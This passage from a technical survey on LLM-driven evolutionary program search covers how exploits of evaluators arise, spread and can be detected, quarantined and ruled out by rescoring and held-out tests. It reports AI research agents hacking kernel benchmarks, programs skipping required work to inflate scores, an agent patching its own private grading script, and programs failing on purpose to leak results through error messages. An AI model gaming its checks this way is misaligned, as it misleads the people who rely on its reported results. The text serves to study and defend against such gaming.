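Their remedy was a deep grid, which holds up to 50 programs per cell. The search picks a cell at random, then draws a parent from it with probability proportional to score. Every new program enters its cell, and if the cell is full, it replaces a randomly chosen occupant, whatever that occupant's score. A program that scored well by luck therefore can't keep its place for long, while a good program persists through children that land in the same cell. With this method, only about 20% of cells were wrong.

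*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) compares deep grids with two methods that score programs repeatedly. The first, archive rescoring, scores every stored program again each generation, updates its average score and sorts it back into the grid. Each cell keeps a few runners-up so it isn't left empty when its best program moves. The second, a strict entry test, scores each new program several times before comparing it with the stored one.

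The tasks were to control a simulated arm, a six-legged robot, a two-dimensional walker and a three-dimensional "ant". Each method had the same number of scorings per generation and ten runs per setting. To judge the final grids, the researchers scored each cell 512 more times and took medians. Deep grids did best on the arm, the six-legged robot and the walker. Archive rescoring and a close variant did best on the ant, the hardest task, when the budget was large enough to use them.

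On the walker task, ordinary MAP-Elites also did worse after correction than a version that generated every new controller at random, without using stored controllers as parents. Both versions kept the best scorer in each cell, so the difference came from how they generated new controllers. Ordinary MAP-Elites keeps scoring near-copies of a stored controller until one scores high by luck, which is less likely with unrelated random controllers.

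Strict entry tests did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites with the smallest budget, and about as well on the six-legged robot and the ant. Flageat and Cully suggest that the tests reject stepping stones. A controller that has just found a new way to walk may have a poor average because it falls over in most trials, but its descendants might walk reliably. Another, simpler explanation is that scoring each newcomer eight times lets the same budget cover only an eighth as many candidates.

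For program search, these results favour admitting promising programs to the archive on little evidence and rescoring them later, when the doubt is about how good they are. The check that a program does the whole task should stay strict at entry, because a program that skips work will get the same undeserved score each time it is rescored.

None of these experiments included an exploit, but a short calculation shows what a deep grid would do with one. Suppose an exploit scores *w* times as high as the honest programs in its cell, each child inherits the exploit with probability ρ, and all children land in the same cell. While exploits are rare, each one produces about ρ*w* new exploits in the time that random replacement removes one. They therefore spread only if

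ρ*w* > 1

An exploit that scores 95 among honest programs that score 60 will die out unless more than 63% of its children inherit the trick. AdaEvolve's scheduler scored almost five times as high as the best complete schedule, so it would spread even if only 21% of its children inherited the trick. If 50% inherited it, such exploits would eventually make up about 37% of the cell. An ordinary grid would keep either exploit in its cell until another program scored higher.

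### When discarding the best program helps

An elitist search never discards its best-scoring program. In evolutionary algorithms, plus selection is elitist because parents compete with their children, while comma selection always discards the parents. Lengler and colleagues showed that randomly placed bonuses of varying size can trap plus selection.

Suppose a 1,000-bit string has ten wrong bits and an undeserved bonus of 3 points. One string in 100 has a bonus, and the bonuses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A child without a bonus must correct three wrong bits at once to match its parent, which happens about once in 23 million mutations. A child that loses a correct bit but has a bonus of at least 4 is about 1,500 times more likely. Selection accepts that child, and a later string then needs an even larger bonus or four corrections to replace it.

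The proof requires that larger bonuses do not become too rare too quickly, so it excludes bonuses with an upper limit. A cap on the evaluator's score would therefore stop the climb. The search would still be stuck, though, because a program without an exploit could at best tie with an exploit at the cap.

Comma selection has a much smaller advantage when all the bonuses are equal, as Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt (2025) proved in *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima*. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* shows that, apart from minor terms, comma selection is no faster than plus selection on jump functions, where a search must cross a dip in the score just before the optimum.

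Discarding parents helps mainly against lucky scores, because children usually inherit an exploit. A program search could get some of the benefit by keeping its highest-scoring programs in the archive but letting their eligibility as parents expire unless a new scoring confirms their value. Nobody seems to have tested this in program search.

### A research agent whose hacking rate fell

The most encouraging result comes from AIDE², a search that always kept its top-scoring candidate as the next parent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this two-loop system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. An agent in the outer loop rewrites the code of a research agent. The rewritten agent then works on machine-learning and algorithm tasks in the inner loop, under a fixed budget, and submits one solution per task.

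In the inner loop, the research agent sees only public scores. The outer loop then grades the agent's solutions on private data it has never seen, and a rewrite becomes the new parent only if its average grade beats the best so far. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

The researchers then tested for hacking on GPU kernels, which had played no part in selection. Each agent sped up kernels in isolation. The team then put the kernels into training runs for three kinds of model and measured how much of the speed-up survived. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training run, the starting agent hacked in 55%, the agent from step 47 in 39%, and the final agent, from step 85, in 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years hacked in 39%.

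Hacking fell from 21 combinations to 12. If the combinations were independent, this drop of 24 percentage points would have a standard error of about 11, so it is probably real. The uncertainty is larger if several combinations share a kernel. The final agent leads the human-built one by only three combinations, which could easily be luck. The test follows the design of the earlier kernel study by Zhao and colleagues, so "hacking" may include some legitimate kernels whose gains disappear in a full training run.

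The separate scores are a plausible cause of the reduced hacking. An agent that tunes its solutions too closely to the public score gets a poor private grade, so the outer loop tends to keep agents whose gains carry over to new data. But Srikanth and colleagues didn't run a comparison with a single shared score, and they can't say which rewrites reduced the hacking.

The final agent's code contains some possible explanations. The prompt includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. The code also penalizes candidates whose scores are far from the median of the top group, but the penalty preserves their order. A replay of the held-out runs showed that it never changed which candidate the agent picked.

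The change most relevant to archives is how the agent chooses parents for its own solutions. The starting agent always chose its top-scoring solution to improve, and in one plotted run nearly all of its solutions came from a single draft. The final agent alternates between five strategies and maintains several lines of solutions. That could slow the spread of an exploit within a task, but the experiment did not test this.

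Hiding the grades does not fully protect the outer loop, because the private grade is itself a proxy score for that loop. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one wrongly accepted rewrite can derail everything after it, because the next rewrite starts from that code. The agent was also not completely separated from its private grading. One held-out scoring script had failed every test case whenever a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this. The patch was a repair, but an agent that can change how its private grading behaves could also inflate its grade, so a team should review any such edit by hand, even a helpful one.

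### Rules for rescoring and quarantine

The experiments provide much stronger support for rescoring than for any way of handling a discovered exploit. No study described here tested a quarantine, so most of the rules below are untested proposals.

1. Record every program that appeared in the prompt, as well as the parent. An exploit copied from one of the other programs in the prompt leaves no trace in the family tree. Zhang and colleagues kept a full record of code changes and scores, which they say makes rollback possible, but they did not test a rollback.

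2. Rescore a program when the search draws it as a parent, and add the result to a running average. In a run of 1,000 iterations, this takes 1,000 extra scorings. Rescoring a full archive of 500 programs every 100 iterations would take 5,000. Rescoring the whole archive worked well for simulated robots, but the cheaper version is untested in program search. Replacing the old score instead of averaging would let one unlucky result undo good progress.

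3. Hold back programs with perfect scores or sudden jumps until a script or a person has checked them. They can stay in the archive, but they should not have children or appear in prompts. This is untested, and it also delays honest breakthroughs. In the main SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, many later agents descended from node 24, which had introduced a tool for exact text replacement. The check should therefore be quick.

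4. When someone confirms an exploit, trace it to the earliest ancestor that has it. If every later ancestor has it too, testing the middle of the line and discarding half each time will find the origin among 64 generations in about six tests. The team should then suspend all descendants of that program, along with programs whose prompts included one of them and the descendants of those programs. If the search uses islands, migration should stop as well. Programs that pass a new check for the flaw can return with fresh scores. This procedure is untested.

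5. Restore the honest programs that the exploit displaced. An ordinary grid deletes the loser of each contest, so this is possible only if the team has kept a few runners-up per cell or a complete log. Archive rescoring already uses runners-up to fill cells when programs move, but nobody has tested them as a defence against exploits.

6. Reuse honest edits by starting from the last clean ancestor and applying the later edits one at a time, without the exploit. For node 114, that would mean keeping the first of its two modifications, if it proved useful, and dropping the second. Some edits mix real improvements with the exploit and need repair by hand. Each rebuilt program should enter the archive as a newcomer, without its old score, because the exploit may have hidden damage to the rest of the code. This is also untested, and it will fail when later edits depend on the one that was removed.

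7. Keep a copy of the exploit outside the archive as a test that every future version of the evaluator must reject. The prompt can state the requirement, such as scheduling every transaction, but it should not contain the exploit or explain how the detector works. The report that exploits were more frequent when agents could see the checking functions gives some support for this, though without rates it is weak evidence.

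## Measuring the effect of each setting and checking the final program

Few researchers have set out to measure how a search's settings change its exploit rate. Most of the evidence comes from searches that people ran for other reasons, often with several settings changed at once. A team with enough computing time can measure these effects on its own task. If it lacks the computing time, it can still check the one program it plans to use, which takes far less work.

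### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment runs every combination of the settings instead of changing one at a time. With two levels each for parent population, edit scope and scoring noise, there are eight combinations. Measuring the effect of the number of candidates takes no extra runs, because the log of a 200-iteration run already contains its first 100 iterations.

| Setting | First level | Second level | What stays fixed |
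|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | First 100 iterations | All 200 iterations | Everything, since both come from the same run |
| Parent population | At most 20 programs | At most 200 programs | Islands and number of programs in the prompt |
| Edit scope | Diffs to one function | Rewrites of the whole editable region | Protected code, model and temperature |
| Scoring noise | Score as measured | Score plus a random error | Number of scorings per program |

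Ten runs for each of the eight combinations make 80 runs. The team can compare the 40 runs with narrow edits to the 40 with wide edits, then split the same 80 runs by population or by noise. It can also check for interactions, such as wide edits raising the risk only when the population is small.

The lower population limit has to be small enough for the search to reach it early, or the two levels will behave alike. Adding noise is simpler than reducing it, because reducing it requires extra scorings, which would change the remaining budget as well as the noise. The engine adds a random number to each score before the search uses it and records the original score in the log. If the added error has √3 times the evaluator's own standard deviation, the total standard deviation doubles.

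The search also needs a known flaw to exploit. The team can leave one check, such as the one for complete schedules, out of the score but have the evaluator still record its result. A script can then count every program that uses this flaw. Oved and colleagues recommend storing this kind of measurement for each candidate, because without it they had to rerun programs to find out which ones had skipped work. The flaw should be easy enough to find that programs exploiting it win perhaps a fifth to four-fifths of the pilot runs. If they almost never win, the experiment cannot show that a setting makes such wins rarer. The results may also depend on how much the flaw raises the score, so the team should also test a second flaw that raises it by much more or much less.

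Runs with the same number of proposals can use different numbers of tokens. In the token comparison by Oved and colleagues, a proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens depending on the task and strategy, and on one task the strategy that used the most tokens used 1.9 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Counting model calls instead barely helped, because calls also differ in length. One solution is to let every run continue until it has reached both 200 proposals and a fixed number of tokens. Comparing runs at 200 proposals isolates the effect on each candidate, and comparing them at equal tokens shows what a team would get from the same token budget.

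The experiment is expensive because 80 runs would use about 390 million tokens, given that forty runs of 200 iterations used 194 million on average in that study. A cheaper model costs less, but its exploit rates may not apply to the model the team eventually uses.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up the capacity of a mobile network, is a good model for how to match conditions across configurations. It compared seven configurations, each with ten runs of 64 proposals. All seven used the same language model, task prompt, evaluator and rule for choosing the final program. The evolutionary configurations used 16 proposals for initial programs and the other 48 for 12 rounds of four edits.

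*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* is a larger example to follow, with 30 search set-ups tested on 12 combinations of a language model and a problem. One part varied only how many of the top-scoring programs could serve as parents. Allowing more parents never did significantly better than always editing the best program. Each set-up had five runs per combination, but the baseline had 30 or 100, enough to estimate how good the best of five runs can be through luck. The best set-up looked significantly better than the baseline when tested on its own (*p* = 0.023), but not after a correction for the number of set-ups tested (*p* = 0.678). The study compared only the scores that the searches selected on, so it can't show whether any setting changed the exploit rate.

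### Four exploit rates

An exploit can be rare among new programs and common among parents, so the experiment should record four rates for every combination of settings.

| Rate | How to calculate it | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Among proposals | Exploits divided by all proposals | The edits find the flaw easily or inherit it |
| In the archive | Exploits divided by stored programs, averaged over the run | The entry rule lets exploits in, or they displace honest programs |
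| Among parents | Draws of an exploit divided by all parent draws | The selection rule favours the exploit's score |
| Among returned programs | Runs that return an exploit divided by all runs | Honest programs could not outscore the exploit |

The first rate counts both newly discovered and inherited exploits. To isolate discovery, the team should also calculate the rate for only those proposals whose parent and prompt contained no exploit. This second rate is the closest match to *p* in the toy model, and is the one to compare between narrow and wide edits.

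The rates can move in different directions. Wide edits might triple the discovery rate but lower the share of returned programs that use an exploit, because wide edits also produce better programs that don't use one. A smaller population might leave the discovery rate unchanged but double the exploit's share of parent draws. A team that recorded only the returned programs would see the final effect in both cases but wouldn't know which setting to change.

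When nobody planted the flaw, the count of exploits depends on a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposals are exploits, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of honest programs. It flags about 110 programs, and about 100 of those are honest. Someone should read a random sample of the flagged programs and correct the exploit rate before comparing settings.

### How many runs the comparison needs

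The limit of about 3/*n* for a clean sample of proposals also applies to *n* independent runs that return no exploit. For small *n*, the exact 95% limit on the true exploit rate *p* is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, none of which returned an exploit | Upper limit on the true rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with an exploit winning in most runs. Even EvoX's 40 clean runs on transaction scheduling are compatible with a true exploit rate as high as about 7%. AdaEvolve's two exploits in 40 runs are compatible with a rate from 0.6% to 17%, so the data do not show that it is more prone to this exploit than EvoX.

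The comparison between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on this task is also weak evidence that the choice of model matters, although it may. If both models had the same exploit rate, a split at least as uneven as the observed 3 of 120 winners against none of 118 would still occur about a quarter of the time.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports a larger clean sample. Error messages exposed the location of the evaluator's file in 120 of 131 failed evaluations, but an audit of 90 runs found no program that used it. If the runs were comparable, that would limit the rate of such use to about 3.3%. The audit also found two runs in which programs deliberately failed so that error messages would carry results back to the model. One had simulated about 150 rules on sequences it had generated itself and returned their rankings. Neither leaked hidden test data, but an audit that checked only for use of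 the evaluator's file might have missed them, because a count of zero covers only the behaviour being checked.

Comparing two settings takes more runs than checking one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. That is 36 runs per setting to tell 20% from 50%, which the 80-run design can manage, but about 430 to tell 5% from 10%. An interaction between two settings takes about four times as many runs as a single effect of the same size. Four rates and several settings also give many chances of a false alarm, so the team should choose its main comparison before looking at the data.

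The team should calculate each rate per run and then compare runs, because many proposals can descend from the same discovery. For example, forty runs might produce 8,000 proposals with 70 exploits, all descended from one discovery. Those 70 exploits count as only one piece of evidence about how often a run discovers the exploit.

Rescoring the final programs more often won't help much if the searches vary widely. *CoEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI researchers develop agent systems, tested each final system three times on three of its benchmarks. Scores varied far less between repeated tests than between researchers, so the large spread across three development runs by the same researcher came from the research process. In that situation, another independent run is more useful than another test of an existing winner.

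### What a log can and cannot replay

Replaying a log means calculating what a different plan would have returned from programs that a search has already generated. It can measure the effect of the number of iterations, because a shorter search is the beginning of a longer one unless the engine adjusts its settings to the planned length. It can also measure the effect of the number of runs, because independent runs don't affect each other, and test a different rule for choosing the final program from those in the log.

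Population size is different because it changes which programs get written. Suppose a logged search could hold 40 programs and the team wants to know what would have happened with 20. The two searches are the same until the smaller one has to discard a program that the larger one kept. If that program later became a parent in the larger search, its descendants wouldn't exist in the smaller one. The smaller search would have drawn other programs as parents instead, and the log doesn't contain the children they would have had.

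Mutation strength changes the search path even sooner, since the first child may differ. Noise can change it as soon as a new score affects which program survives or becomes a parent. The log can show how noise would affect the choice of winner from the stored programs, but not how it would have affected the search that produced them.

Replays also become misleading when they use most of the available runs. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), guided search led random draws by 40.2 points with five draws and by only 7.6 with 60. According to the paper, any such curve ends at the best program in a finite pool, so the narrowing gap reflects the size of the pool. Similarly, in the IBM grid, a replay of all 40 AdaEvolve runs always includes the two exploits, which makes discovery look certain. If each run has a 5% chance of finding an exploit, 40 new runs would find none 13%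 of the time.

A team can still use a log to test a single edit. EvoReplay, a tool from Pelleriti and colleagues, restores the prompt behind a logged program and runs it through a model again. The researchers chose 36 programs that had set new best scores and repeated each prompt ten times. Nearly all the replays ran, but they almost never reproduced the original program, and at the median they recovered 76% of its score. The logged program was therefore one draw from a wide range of programs its prompt could produce.

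The same method could compare edit scopes with little compute. A team could take 50 parent programs that don't exploit the evaluator, generate ten children from each with narrow edits and ten with wide edits, and count the exploits under each setting. Luck in earlier selection would not affect the comparison because both settings would start from the same programs. This estimates only the discovery rate, so measuring the effects on the archive, the parent draws and the returned programs would still require complete searches.

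### Public and private scores in EvoTrace

EvoReplay works on EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 search runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected from four frameworks (OpenEvolve, EvoX, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve). The runs cover six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, use five language models and last 100 iterations each. The dataset records 10,672 distinct programs with their full source code, prompts, parents and evaluator output. A team would need to log roughly the same data to calculate the four exploit rates.

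The contest problems come from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, and have both public and private tests. The searches used the public tests to select programs. For 30 combinations of framework and problem, Pelleriti and colleagues then measured how much the private test score changed between the starting program and the program with the best public score at the end of the search.

In nine of the 30, the private result got worse although the public score improved. Six of those losses were below 200 rating points, and some were only one to three points, which hardly counts as a failure. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points.

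On the problem ahc024, OpenEvolve's winning program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. Both had improved their public scores, so a team that saw only those scores could not have told which program to use. The safer framework varied by problem. OpenEvolve's winning program on ahc046 had the largest loss of all, and on ahc027 ShinkaEvolve gained 30 points while the other three frameworks got worse.

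Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. That seems plausible, but 30 results are a small sample for separating the effects of ten problems from those of four frameworks, and the frameworks differ in many settings at once. The rescoring also doesn't distinguish exploits from lucky scores on the public tests or from programs that fail on unfamiliar cases. It strongly supports testing winners on private data but provides little evidence about which setting to change.

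### Freezing and rescoring a shortlist

The team chooses a shortlist for the final check before it sees any held-out scores. The list should include the starting program, the winner of each run and earlier programs that once held the top score, in case an exploit replaced them late in the run. In the 1,500-iteration cache search, such a list would have included the legitimate program from iteration 1,073.

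In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection. Their searches rewrote descriptions of combinatorial problems so that a solver could solve them faster. Each search used eight training instances. Afterward, they ran the original program and every program that had set a new record on eight validation instances, and returned the fastest. They measured the result on sixteen further instances.

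This selection improved the average held-out speed-up of all ten search strategies, compared with returning the fastest program from training. Of 240 runs, 144 returned a program that was faster than the original on the final test, and 67 returned the original because no program beat it in validation. The remaining 29 returned a program that beat the original in validation but not on the final test, which is why the third set of instances is necessary.

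Choosing from a shortlist creates a new winner's curse, though a smaller one than the search did. If ten programs are equally good and each validation score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring program will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. The team should therefore report a score from tests used in neither the search nor this choice. Hu and Tang's audit with 64 unused items shows that even a small set can remove the average bias, though single estimates stay imprecise.

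If there are too few unused tests for two separate sets, the team can split one set repeatedly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* does this for benchmark results with a method called SIREN, which freezes the candidates and splits the unused items in two many times. For each split, it uses one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the result. Averaging over the splits gives an estimate with a confidence interval.

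The held-out score also needs a baseline from outside the search. In its first search, *EvoRank* evolved the training objective of a hotel-ranking model, and scores on the selection data rose steadily. On about 60,000 held-out queries, the best objective beat its starting program by only 0.0002 on the main ranking measure, a difference that chance could easily explain. A random search with the same budget did as well or better, which showed that the evolutionary search had added nothing. Comparing the search's own programs could not have shown this. A second search, which could edit the whole ranking pipeline, kept about 70% of its gain on the held-out queries.

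### Enforcing the output rules and reading the code

Programs that do well on new tests can still be exploits, so the next step is to check their outputs against every rule of the task. The checker should be separate from the search's evaluator and work from the original inputs. On Cloudcast, a checker that used the program's own list of prices would repeat the evaluator's mistake.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* divides an evaluator's tests into three tiers: whether the code can and should run, whether its output is correct, and how well it performs. For AlphaEvolve searches, the guide recommends partial credit for correctness, so a program passing four of five tests scores 0.8. It also suggests penalties such as −10,000 for exploits. Partial credit helps a search repair a promising program, but it is dangerous at the final check, because a program that fails one test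 in five by skipping work may gain more from speed than it loses in credit. The final check should therefore reject any program that breaks a rule, whatever its score.

The programs that remain are few enough for a person to read, starting with the edits that raised the score most. These edits should be removed one at a time to see which ones matter. *EvoRank* did this in five evaluations and found that one component of its best objective was harmful. Replacing that component with a constant improved all three measures.

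Reading the program also lets a team decide whether an unusual trick is acceptable. The largest gain that Michailidis and colleagues found was a program that ran 250.7 times as fast as the original. It fixed part of the answer in advance, which restricted the solutions it could return. This was allowed because any one valid solution was enough for the task, but the program would be wrong for a user who needed every solution.

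If the search could do more than write code, the reader needs its records as well as the final program. *CoEvoBench* audited 75 runs and found no answers or test content in the final code of any of them. The violations it confirmed were in the training data, the model's weights or the development process, and it found them by examining commands, file access and training data from the whole run.

### Repairing the evaluator and comparing old runs

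If the final check uncovers a flaw, the team should repair the evaluator and rescore the old programs, as it would during a search. But the new scores don't show what the old searches would have found with the repaired evaluator, because once an exploit has taken over, a search may spend hundreds of iterations on its descendants. Comparing the settings fairly therefore requires rerunning all of them with the same repaired evaluator. If someone finds an unplanned flaw halfway through the crossed experiment, all eight combinations have to start again.

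The test conditions must also stay the same. When Poudel and colleagues rescored their two corrected cache programs, they discarded 88% of the cache, a harder test than the 83% discarded in the searches. Part of the fall in score may therefore come from the higher compression, and the corrected scores are not directly comparable with those from the other runs in that sweep.

When earlier studies used the flawed evaluator, it is best to publish scores from both the flawed and corrected versions and label them. In their first paper, Oved and colleagues kept the official transaction-scheduling score so that others could compare results, and described the exploit separately. In their second, they counted only programs that scheduled every transaction and left out three runs whose top programs were all exploits. Leaving out three of 120 runs changes little, but leaving out many would make a setting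 that often produces exploits look better than it is, so such runs should count as failures.

Shortcuts in the experiment or the final check tend to produce recognizable results:

| Shortcut | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Running each setting only a few times | The ranking of settings changes when someone repeats the experiment |
| Matching proposals instead of tokens | A setting with long prompts leads, and its lead shrinks at equal tokens |
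| Checking only the returned programs | Exploits seem rare, but many archived programs share the same suspicious score |
| Reporting the score used for selection | The winner loses points on new tests while the starting program does not |
| Rescoring without checking the output rules | The winner keeps its high score on every new test but leaves out part of the work |
| Skipping the code review | The program passes every check and then fails on a case that no test covered |
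| Repairing the evaluator without new runs | Former winners score below honest programs from earlier in the same run |
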